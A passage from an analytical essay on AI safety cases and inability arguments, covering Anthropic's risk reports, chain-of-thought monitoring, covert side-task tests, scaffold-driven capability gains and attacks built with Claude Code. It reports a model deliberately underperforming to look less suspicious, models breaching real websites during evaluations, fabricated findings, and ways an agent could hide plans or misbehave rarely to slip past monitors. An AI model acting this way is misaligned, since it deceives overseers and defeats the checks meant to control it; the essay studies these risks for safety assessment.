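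Opus 4.6 had by then reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests for AI research ability. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, points out that Anthropic's judgement then rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. None of them believed that three months of better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. The question did cover the system and not just the model, but the answers were forecasts about scaffolds that nobody had built yet. The staff's estimates of the model's effect on productivity also ranged from 30% to 700%.

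For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic no longer ran those automated tests and relied instead on its staff's experience with the model and on signs of whether its research was speeding up. The card reports tests in which several agents work together on a programming benchmark, but lists them under general capabilities, not in the chapter on catastrophic risk.

### The judgement on new biological weapons

Anthropic calls its most serious biological and chemical threshold CB-2. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the few leading specialists it would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it.

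The decision rests mostly on tests with people. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights that only a world-leading expert could give. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants thought they couldn't have done the task without the model.

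Anthropic nevertheless found weaknesses it considers disqualifying. The model rarely had new ideas, accepted weak framings, sometimes misrepresented the literature and misjudged how specific a laboratory plan has to be. Better scaffolds and prompts helped somewhat, but Anthropic writes that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort".

Much depends on that claim, because the threshold covers any scaffold a capable team might build. But Anthropic also writes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for experts with long experience of language models. If so, the experts in these sessions may not have got the most out of the model.

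Outside reviewers agreed that, on the public evidence, Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't cross the threshold. They objected that the decision depended on few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of this risk. They also suspected that the standard RNA test had not shown the model's best performance. One million tokens cost about $50, while the reviewers estimated that a suitable researcher earns $150 to $250 an hour, or $300 to $750 for the two to three hours that the human participants had. They estimated that the participants had two to ten times the model's resources, and asked Anthropic to raise the model's budget or show how its score changes with the budget.

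The objection to the RNA test seems fair, especially given how the threshold is defined, since a well-resourced team wouldn't stop at $50. But a higher score probably wouldn't have changed the decision, because Mythos 5.1 had already reached the lower level and Anthropic treats the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient. Too little effort in the expert sessions would be more serious, because those sessions produced the findings that kept the model below the threshold.

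### What the rules require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, sets thresholds, including CB-2 and the one for AI research, by what people could achieve with a model. A model crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress. Neither threshold is defined for a bare model, so testing a model without tools can't show that it stays below them.

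Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California's frontier AI law and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The July 2025 version of the Code asks signatories to use state-of-the-art methods to elicit a model's capabilities, for instance by adjusting scaffolds, tools and computing time or by fine-tuning the model. The effort has to match what realistic misusers could do, and the scaffolds and tools have to match how the developer expects people to use the model. A company that plans to sell a coding agent therefore can't rely on testing the model in a plain chat window.

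### Reasoning without visible text

Anthropic still makes one kind of inability argument in its reports, and it concerns something close to the bare model. *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses whether Claude Mythos Preview could cause serious harm by acting against its developer's wishes, for example by planting backdoors in code, sabotaging safety research or copying its own weights to an outside computer.

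Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview may be able to carry out all of these tasks if it has enough computing time, nobody monitors it, and it can fail and try again, but argues that the model couldn't do them reliably in secret. Part of the evidence concerns opaque reasoning, which means doing a complex task without a chain of thought, or with one that doesn't mention the task.

For the February report, Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on mathematics problems that had not leaked into their training data, and made them answer without a chain of thought. It then estimated the time horizon, which is how many minutes a human would need for problems that a model solves half the time. The time horizon was about 2.4 minutes for both models. It rose to about 3.3 minutes, an increase of almost 40%, when the prompt repeated the problem five times.

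The increase fits He and colleagues' point about filler tokens, because repeating the problem also makes the computation wider. It means that even a test without tools or a chain of thought depends on the prompt. A horizon of 2.4 minutes on mathematics problems doesn't mean that the models can plan sabotage for 2.4 minutes, and the time a person takes doesn't convert into a number of steps in the network.

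For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports only that the time horizon is much longer with a chain of thought than without one. The public version omits the figures, and Anthropic notes in a footnote that it removed some content to protect its intellectual property. Without the figures, the April argument is hard to check at its most important point, particularly since Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 by more than earlier releases had improved on their predecessors.

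The argument itself goes as follows:

1. Chains of thought often leave out information that influenced the answer, so reading them is not a reliable way to catch harmful intentions in general.
2. When a model benefits from writing out a long line of reasoning, the text seems to contain that reasoning in readable form.
3. If a topic doesn't appear in the text, the model can therefore reason about it only inside its forward passes, which limits how sophisticated that reasoning can be.
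4. So on tasks that need many steps in sequence, the model should be much less capable in secret than in the open.

Step 2 could fail if the model hid a code in its wording. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview lists a test for this under capabilities for evading safeguards. Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and performance didn't drop, so the model wasn't relying on a hidden code for these problems. This result is compatible with the losses that He and colleagues found with filler, because a paraphrase keeps the intermediate steps.

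The argument could also fail if a model works on one problem while writing about another. Mythos Preview can benefit a little from filler such as "1 2 3" in place of its reasoning, so it does some useful computation while producing irrelevant text. Anthropic considers this a much smaller risk because the computation has to be almost entirely parallel. A long chain of thought about an innocent task would allow the same kind of hidden computation, with the same limit.

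The evidence is narrower than the conclusion. The paraphrase test covered mathematics, and Anthropic has not broadly assessed which relevant tasks the model can do without extended thinking. Some harmful behaviour needs hardly any sequential reasoning. For example, a model could deliberately do slightly bad work on a safety project just by making an occasional plausible mistake. A technical error also gave the software that assigns rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. This could have taught the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the error had a significant effect.

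### What this means for an agent

Memory, messages and other instances of the model usually weaken an inability argument because they add capability, but in Anthropic's argument they can also help the defender. An agent that can't work out a complex plan inside its forward passes has to write the plan down to follow it over many steps. If it passes the plan to a subagent or saves it for a later session, it has to use text that a monitor could read. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was probably unable to hide complex plans in such text, including in sessions that use memory, subagents or automatic summaries of earlier text.

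This argument depends on somebody reading the text, as well as on the model's inability. In February, an automatic monitor within Anthropic covered at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside customers, apart from the ordinary channels for users to report problems. A model with weak opaque reasoning is therefore less constrained in a customer's agent than it is within Anthropic.

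Tools also complicate the argument, because a program can carry out millions of sequential steps that don't appear in the chain of thought. The time horizon for mathematics without a chain of thought doesn't bound this computation. The model still has to write the program, which leaves a trace, but the person or model reading that trace has to understand what the program is for.

One of Anthropic's exercises shows why tests should include memory. Researchers trained a model to put flaws into code only after it had worked in several contexts with the same external memory file. An evaluator who started every test with an empty file would never trigger the behaviour.

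Anthropic also uses SHADE-Arena to test whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Among runs with long chains of thought, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. Neither optimising the prompt nor using a variant trained to comply with harmful requests significantly raised its success rate. Anthropic did not fine-tune specifically for this task, partly because training against a monitor that reads the chain of thought could teach the model a skill it wouldn't otherwise have.

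A low success rate is more reassuring here than in the RNA test, because someone who misuses a model in private can discard a hundred failed attempts, while an agent under surveillance may be caught at the first one. When Anthropic told Mythos Preview to act only if it was confident of succeeding, the model attempted just one of the SHADE-Arena tasks and succeeded about 35% of the time. On a second benchmark, the same prompt lowered its success rate, so the 35% may be a coincidence.

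A model could also misbehave rarely, perhaps once in a thousand sessions, and might get through testing unnoticed. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could act at a requested low rate when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness, such as a long random identifier, and explained how to use it. In more realistic settings without these aids, all the models Anthropic tested stopped acting altogether. But many agents can get a random number by running a one-line program. The call would appear in the log, so whether an agent can misbehave rarely without being noticed again depends on which tools it has and who checks how it uses them.

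### The August report and after

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report made the argument more general. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, one of the report's main claims is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The evidence is that they are bad at opaque reasoning, keeping things out of their chains of thought, disguising their actions and choosing the right moment to act. The claim also covers an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

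thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but is sceptical of the evidence. All of it comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation and perform badly on purpose. It also says little about a deployment in which nobody monitors the chain of thought. Anthropic had considered deliberate underperformance in April and thought it unlikely, partly because scores on the secret tasks had risen plausibly from one model to the next. It did find one case in a different test, where Mythos Preview had several suspiciously good solutions to choose from and submitted a worse one so as to look less suspicious.

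Results from later models haven't clearly weakened the claim, but the trend is not reassuring. In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5's covert capabilities did not lower the company's confidence compared with earlier models. In September, it described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at controlling visible reasoning and completing secret side tasks, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

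Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", citing a series of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. According to thezvi, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times in one evaluation, and in three incidents they broke into real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review afterwards. The evaluators meant to test a model in a closed environment, but the system they ran had the internet as one of its tools.

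### What a failed attempt rules out

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all eight attempts. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, this rules out a success rate above about 31%, with 95% confidence. The result is still compatible with a success rate of 1%, and at that success rate someone who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. To rule out a 1% success rate with the same confidence, the evaluator would need 299 failures in a row.

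That calculation applies only to the tested configuration. Three hundred failures with one scaffold can't be used to estimate the success rate with another, because the evaluator didn't sample scaffolds at random from all those that people might build. Opus 4.6 scored below the kernel threshold in Anthropic's standard setup but above it with a different scaffold, and measuring the standard setup more precisely would not have revealed this. Developers can add a safety margin for future scaffolds, but they have to forecast how large it should be.

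A theorem covers every system that meets its conditions, including systems that nobody has tested. But He and colleagues' ceiling doesn't apply to agents that write long chains of thought or run code, so developers have only tests for most deployed agents.

The two kinds of evidence are closest on opaque reasoning. Anthropic's figure of 2.4 minutes is an estimate, for two models and one set of mathematics problems, of how long a problem can be before the network fails. The theorem doesn't specify this limit, and nobody has a comparable figure for planning sabotage, the task that matters for the safety claim.

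## What deployed agent systems show

Several agent systems have done difficult things outside any evaluation. In 2024, a system called Big Sleep found a security flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and the security research team Google Project Zero (2024) published the details of the run. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group misused the company's coding agent, Claude Code. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, September 2026) reports on Claude agents that searched DNA databases for unknown enzyme systems. In all three cases, the model was only one part of the system that did the work.

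| | Big Sleep | Espionage campaign | DNA search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Scaffold | a loop that ran the model's tool calls | a framework that split up the work and kept track of it for days | a planning agent and a reviewing agent for each task |
| Tools | code browser, debugger | mostly standard open-source security software | code, databases, literature search |
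| Data | SQLite's source code and recent changes to it | whatever the agents found on the targets' networks | 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins |
| People | selected the changes, prepared the test version | chose the targets, approved each major step | wrote the brief, reviewed the reports, did the lab work |

### A flaw in SQLite

The Big Sleep team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones by hand, and had the agent look for related mistakes that might remain elsewhere. They thought models of the time were better suited to this than to an open-ended search for flaws.

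The flaw involved a field that normally holds a column number but holds −1 if a query refers to the row's ID. One function did not handle the −1 and wrote to memory just before the start of an array. An ordinary build would have corrupted memory without warning, but the team had given the agent a build with debugging checks on, so the program stopped and reported the faulty line.

The agent started with a different function, and its first test failed because this build didn't have a module the test needed. After the debugger returned the error message, the agent looked up which modules were available, wrote a new test with one of them and eventually crashed the program. It replaced its vague explanation of what was wrong with a precise one only after the crash.

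The debugger helped in this run because the model didn't have to trace the program's execution in text. The model also had relevant knowledge of its own. It often went straight to a suitable module, and the team remarks that it seemed to know much more about SQLite than they did. We don't know whether Gemini 1.5 Pro could have found the flaw by reading the code alone, because Google Project Zero reports no run without the tools. The team also doesn't report how many of the other changes yielded no finding.

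The team compared the agent with fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to make it fail. A standard fuzzer did not find the flaw in 150 CPU-hours, but the team thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as their agent.

### The espionage campaign

The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful before Anthropic banned its accounts. Its framework divided the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate, gave them to separate instances of Claude, and carried the results from one session to the next. The operators also posed as employees of security firms to get the model to cooperate. Anthropic writes that the group's development work focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities". An evaluator who gave the model one such task at a time might have missed what the whole system could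 do.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but a share of the effort can differ greatly from a share of the capability. In one sequence from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, but the person used those minutes to decide whether to go ahead. Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic based the estimate on the pattern of requests to Claude, and it can't see work the group did by other means.

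Nobody ran the bare model for comparison, and doing so would have told us little, because a model without tools can't connect to a network. Measuring how far the same people would get with the same software but without Claude would be more useful, but nobody has done that either.

### The DNA search

Anthropic's scientists gave the agents one brief, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, using 215.6 million tokens over 949 sessions. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review.

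An agent reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme gene, from viruses that infect bacteria, wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The gene sits next to a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced repeats, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's scientists then found in the lab that the repeats produce separate short RNAs. They don't yet know what the system does and haven't shown that the enzyme is active.

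The agents used about one token for every nine protein clusters, so the model can't have read the whole database, and ordinary software must have done most of the filtering. Their 215.6 million tokens are also more than 200 times what a million-token context can hold, so no single instance could have had all of this text in context at once. But the decisive observation seems to have come from the network itself, since Yoon and colleagues attribute it to specific signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This is unusually direct evidence about the role of one component, though only for one step. A bare model couldn't have attempted the whole task, because it has no access to the database. The informative comparison would be with a single instance given the same database and the same number of tokens, but the preprint's abstract mentions no such comparison.

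How much people contributed is in dispute. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reports Anthropic's response that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them.

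How the pattern was found matters for judging the system's capability as well as for scientific credit. If the agents found it on their own, anyone with the model, a similar scaffold and the database might be able to make such discoveries. If experts steered them, the capability belongs to a system that includes those experts, and other users might not get the same result. If the Copenhagen work had reached the model, part of the discovery would be recall. The transcripts support Anthropic's account, because the agent described the repeats before comparing them with known systems and the literature. But people had already chosen the enzyme family and the database, and they decided which reports to follow up. Those choices may have made a large difference even if nobody intervened during the 21.5 hours.

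### What a success establishes

A single success refutes the claim that a system can't do something. If the claim covers a system that includes the network, the debugger and a person's hint, it doesn't matter which of them made the difference. Anyone who can assemble the same parts may be able to repeat the success.

Finding out which part was responsible requires a controlled comparison, like those with and without Python, and a few have been done for working research agents. Biomni is a biology agent with hundreds of tools. *A Research Agent for All Biology* reports that across ten tests, experts rated Biomni's instructions for cloning DNA at about 4.5 out of 5, on par with those of human experts and much higher than those of Claude 4 Sonnet alone. This comparison doesn't show which of the tools Biomni needed.

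Luebbert and colleagues had several agents retrieve virus sequences from a public database, and even the strongest models weren't accurate enough to build reliable datasets. When the team added a single component, a conventional retrieval program that always handles the same request in the same way, accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

The missing component can also be a person's knowledge. Anthropic describes an agent for diagnosing rare diseases whose default approach differed substantially from a clinician's. Researchers interviewed an expert, wrote down the diagnostic process step by step and taught it to the agent, which then performed well. An evaluator without such an expert could have underestimated what the same weights can do.

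Failures establish much less than successes, because the setup may be at fault. SQLite's own tests and a large public fuzzing service had both missed the flaw that Big Sleep found. The fuzzing service missed it because its setup left out the module with the faulty function. Published cases are also a biased sample, since companies announce discoveries and attacks more readily than unsuccessful agent runs. We can't use them to estimate how often agent systems fail, or to argue that they can't do something just because no published case shows it.

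### Capability gains outside the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, cite Big Sleep and the espionage campaign in the position paper *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They argue against relying mainly on what they call model-level governance, which assumes that a model's capabilities depend primarily on the computing power and data used to train it. They describe three ways capability can grow without a better base model.

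Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model runs, for instance on longer reasoning or more attempts. Goemans and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. In another case, a method for combining many attempts let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model match OpenAI's o3-mini. This is a particular safety problem if the smaller model has open weights, because its developer can't enforce safeguards on other people's computers.

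Systems gain comes from tools, prompts, scaffolds and teams of agents. Most products built on a model add little to what the best systems can already do, but a few, such as Big Sleep, add a lot. Building a good scaffold costs far less than training a model, and once someone publishes the design, anyone can copy it. Goemans and colleagues also count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as systems gain, so a "non-model" gain in their sense can include changes to the model's weights.

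Asset gain comes from resources that the developer and its testers lack, such as classified data, government expertise or specialised hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training computation would have. Only a few actors hold such assets, which limits how many people could misuse them, but the developer can't test the effect of assets it doesn't have.

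The three sources often occur together. In work Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude designed small proteins that bind to chosen targets. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports a 40% success rate on one target, compared with 3.7% for the human entrants in an earlier competition. Claude chose the binding sites and screened the candidates, but existing open-source programs did the design and folding calculations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. In one mode the system could use up to 12,500 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips within 48 hours, equivalent to about 260 chips running throughout. Unless the competitors had similar programs and computing power, the gap in success rates doesn't measure Claude's own contribution.

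Goemans and colleagues conclude that testing before release may become "structurally inefficient". A developer tests for a limited time with the scaffolds it knows, while outsiders keep building new ones for as long as the model is available. Better base models make testing harder because they can use more complicated scaffolds. They therefore recommend that developers keep testing models after release and ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than look for an absolute ceiling. They also recommend forecasting, which seems most promising for inference gain, where researchers have begun to find regular trends. Systems gain is harder to extrapolate, and even the present size of asset gain is difficult to estimate.

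### Is the base model still the main constraint?

Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that scaffolds and extra computation can't achieve much unless the base model is already good. They concede that many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest level still depends on the best models. They want to add to model-level governance rather than replace it, and say only that its relative returns "may diminish".

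The reply works for their purpose, which is to decide where governments and companies should direct their efforts. It doesn't fully answer the objection for an inability argument, which depends on the most that a given system can do. Here the objection is partly right, since some of the models Pati and colleagues tested gained nothing from Python. But a limit set by the base model can be well above what the developer has measured, as Opus 4.6's result on the kernel task showed.

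It may not be possible to say how much of a capability comes from the model and how much from the rest of the system. Suppose a strong model without tools and a weak model with tools each solve none of a set of tasks, but the strong model with tools solves 60%. Adding tools to the strong model raises the score by 60 points, and so does replacing the weak model with the strong one while keeping the tools. Both comparisons are correct, but a developer who reports only the second, which attributes the whole gain to the model, could make the tools look irrelevant.

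## How safety cases define the system they cover

Developers don't have to show how much of a capability comes from the model if their safety case makes a claim about everything they deploy. Clymer and colleagues begin with this whole system, which they call the macrosystem and define as all the AI models, the other software and the people needed to run them safely. Their example is OpenAI's millions of GPT-4 instances, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for changing the scope of the deployment.

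The developer lists the outcomes it wants to rule out and justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that nobody can steal the weights. Because the macrosystem is too large to analyse in one piece, the developer divides it into subsystems, such as one agent and the classifier that monitors its outputs. It then assesses what each subsystem could do alone and what several could do together.

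Inability arguments are easiest to make for a single subsystem. Clymer and colleagues note that a large group of agents might be able to develop a biological weapon by sharing insights, even if one agent could not do so alone. They suggest measuring how the quality of this weapons research changes with 10, 100 and 1,000 instances of the agent, though a large group might also hide its ability.

The number of instances matters even if they don't cooperate. If each of n subsystems had an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a million subsystems and a chance of one in a million each, that is 63%. Clymer and colleagues think this formula is wrong for AI, because a developer who catches one failed attempt can shut down all the other subsystems. If attempts continue until one succeeds or the developer catches one, the chance of a catastrophe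 is s/(s + c), where s is the chance that an attempt succeeds and c is the chance that the developer catches it. With s at 1% and c at 20%, the chance of a catastrophe is about 5%. This lower figure depends on the developer catching failed attempts, so it supports a control argument and doesn't show that the system is unable to cause harm.

### Parts that are safe on their own

Testing every subsystem separately can miss a capability that needs two of them. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this with a very small example. The paper describes a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules, each of which adds a new capability once all its prerequisites are present. If a forbidden capability requires both A and B, an agent with only A and an agent with only B can't reach it separately, but they can together.

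In the lock example, one agent might have the log of codes and another might have a code interpreter. A developer who tested and approved each agent separately would have approved a team that can find the secret positions.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, since researchers in logic programming and computer security have long known of the same effect. It does rule out a common kind of diagram, in which each arrow leads from one capability to another. In such a diagram, if neither agent has a path to the forbidden capability, the pair has none either. Spera also examined 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks of tool use and found joint requirements in 42.6% of them. (Spera works for a software company and has a provisional patent on the method, so there is a commercial interest in the result.)

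With a complete list of rules, a simple algorithm can quickly compute everything a given combination can reach. It's hard to see how a developer could write such a list for a general-purpose agent, whose tools include a programming language.

### Two ways to allow for better scaffolds

In the standard inability argument of Clymer and colleagues, an AI that fails the red team's proxy tasks even after fine-tuning counts as unable to cause the harm. Besides well-chosen tasks, this inference needs three further claims:

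1. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the AI's ability to do such tasks.
2. The AI will still fail the tasks later in the deployment, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
3. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with users and the AI itself.

Clymer and colleagues discuss scaffolds under the last claim, which they expect to be hard to justify. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations can show what the weights can learn from them, but not how the model would perform in a scaffold that nobody has built yet. They suggest that developers either demonstrate a margin of safety or monitor progress in scaffolding and reassess the system, since a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a task.

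A model has a margin of safety if it is so far from a dangerous capability that no likely scaffold would close the gap. Developers measure the margin by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and on the task's separate steps. For GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, the margin was obviously large. Clymer and colleagues rate such evaluations as potentially strong evidence but poorly suited to more capable systems, because they think an AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

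Margins in cybersecurity have since shrunk. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% about two years later. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for experts with more than ten years of experience. Newer models therefore need less help from a scaffold to become dangerous, though these figures compare successive models and don't measure how much scaffolds add.

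The apparent margin also depends on how much computation the evaluator allows. The AI Security Institute estimates models' time horizons, meaning how long a cyber task they can complete, using a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It acknowledges that both lead it to understate what models can do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a time horizon. In separate experiments on simulated networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks a larger budget would improve the results further.

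Monitoring works only if the developer can withdraw the model, so Clymer and colleagues require the weights to be secure. It does not help with a model whose weights are public. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A developer can still withdraw its own closed model when a better scaffold appears, but an attacker may soon be able to use the scaffold with an open model of similar ability.

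Withdrawing a closed model in time is also hard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a hypothetical promise to detect a new type of cyberattack and take the AI offline within seven days. Monitoring has to detect the attack within one day, the developer has to revise its safety case, and managers have to shut the system down within a day of learning that the safety claim is false. If these three parts are independent and have illustrative confidence levels of 60%, 90% and 80%, the chance that all of them hold is 43%. Attackers try to stay unnoticed, and a company may hesitate to follow an emergency procedure that costs it a lot of money.

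### The cyber template, node by node

*Safety case template for frontier AI* structures its argument as a tree. The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and each level below divides a claim into more specific ones until a test result can support them. One branch concerns a person without technical expertise who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI would not raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The tests use capture-the-flag exercises as proxies for real attacks, and the solver breaks into a target to find a hidden string.

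What other people can build around the model matters first when evaluators choose tests. An attacker could ask the model for advice in a chat window, or a technically skilled attacker could build an agent on it. The agent may be more capable than an attacker using the chat window, so the template treats it as a separate case. Evaluators give the agent the exercises to solve alone or with some hints.

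A low score supports the argument only if the evaluators also show that they drew out the model's capabilities "to the fullest extent required by the risk model". This is a separate claim in the template, labelled C7.x, and it can be false because the evaluators made too little effort or the model deliberately performed badly. The highest standard of effort includes tools such as a web browser, agent scaffolds and fine-tuning. Evaluators should keep revising the prompts and scaffolds until they see no more accidental failures and further work brings little improvement. The AI Security Institute's experiments with 100 million tokens apparently had not reached that point.

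The template allows less effort when the attacker is less sophisticated. That seems risky for agents, because a novice who couldn't design a good scaffold may be able to download one that an expert published.

The template suggests that evaluators track what others achieve by monitoring public leaderboards for agents, including GAIA, SWE-bench and Cybench (a set of capture-the-flag tasks), and by following developer communities and new research papers. This evidence is useful but incomplete, because a leaderboard's average score may not reveal a scaffold that works for one particular attack.

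The template lists possible reasons why the argument could fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. Two of them concern capability outside the model:

- People who improve a scaffold may keep it to themselves, so evaluators never learn of it (D8.1).
- Attackers, especially states, may have better data for fine-tuning, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities (D8.2).

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how likely these defeaters are to hold. They had 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play experts in different fields and revise their estimates over several rounds. The averages were 62% for undisclosed improvements and 73% for better data. These figures deserve little weight because the estimates all came from the same small model, not from independent experts. Barrett and colleagues expect that more work on the safety case would mitigate most of the defeaters.

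The template assumes, without evidence, that insufficient effort and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons a test could underestimate the system. A test could also underestimate the system if the developer adds a tool to the product after testing.

### What a conservative threshold assumes

The proposed remedy for both defeaters is a conservative threshold, low enough that later improvements would not make a system that passes the test dangerous. Suppose a system becomes dangerous at a score of 60%, and better scaffolds, tools and data can add at most 20 points while it is available. The developer then has to set the threshold no higher than 40%, and a system that scores above the threshold fails the test.

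The remedy therefore depends on how accurately g is estimated, and the template includes no method for estimating it. Buhl and colleagues make the estimate explicit in their sketch with a one-year buffer, and they list trend extrapolation among the evidence. But past gains vary too much to suggest a standard buffer, as Pati and colleagues' tests with and without Python showed.

The subtraction also hides how quickly performance can change on tasks with many steps. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the attack in about 3% of attempts. A scaffold that raises the success rate per step to 90% raises the rate for the whole attack to about 35%. An evaluator who measured only complete attacks without the scaffold would have seen a success rate close to zero and inferred a wide margin. Testing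 the steps separately, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, would have given a better warning.

The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* suggests using the template for systems with low capabilities. As scores approach the threshold, confidence in the argument should fall, because the argument depends more on whether the tests measure the real risk, whether the threshold is right and whether the model is holding back. The institute expects stronger systems to need arguments about safeguards as well, but these will usually still include inability claims, such as that the AI isn't capable enough to cause harm on purpose.

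### Google DeepMind's scheming case

One such claim is that a model couldn't successfully scheme, or secretly pursue a goal its developer doesn't want. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) base an inability case on two capabilities they consider necessary for successful scheming. Stealth is a model's ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Situational awareness is its ability to reason about itself, its surroundings and its deployment, and to use the conclusions to reach a goal. They argue that a model that fails their tests of both is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming.

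There are five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In the reported results, the model passed 3 of the 11 situational awareness challenges, which Google DeepMind did not consider a concerning level. The challenges test the model as an agent, with a scaffold that runs its commands. In one, the agent has to notice that a setting in its scaffold limits the length of its output, and change that setting.

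The safety case is easier to challenge on situational awareness than on stealth, because the system around a model can supply information the model can't work out itself. A model that can't work out how often someone checks its logs may find the schedule in a file. It could also learn from notes from earlier sessions which actions led to a review. A low situational awareness score is therefore good evidence about a deployed system only if the tested agent had access to the same kinds of files and notes.

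In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind wrote that the model almost always solved three situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its stealth results were similar to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If both capabilities are necessary, the argument would still hold as long as the model failed at stealth, but it would then depend on five tests instead of sixteen.

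### The critique from safety engineering

All these cases mainly address whether a finished system is safe to release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, object to this in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In industries with a long tradition of safety cases, engineers begin the case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. The case can include analyses of the whole system and of its components. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of choices engineers made throughout its development, and a successful test is only part of the evidence.

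They criticise Clymer and colleagues for limiting the safety case to a "deployment window". They also criticise the cyber template for supporting a claim about new kinds of attack with evidence but no argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues' seven-day example shows why that argument matters, because evidence that a company has a monitoring system and an emergency plan is of little use until someone specifies how quickly each has to work and in what order.

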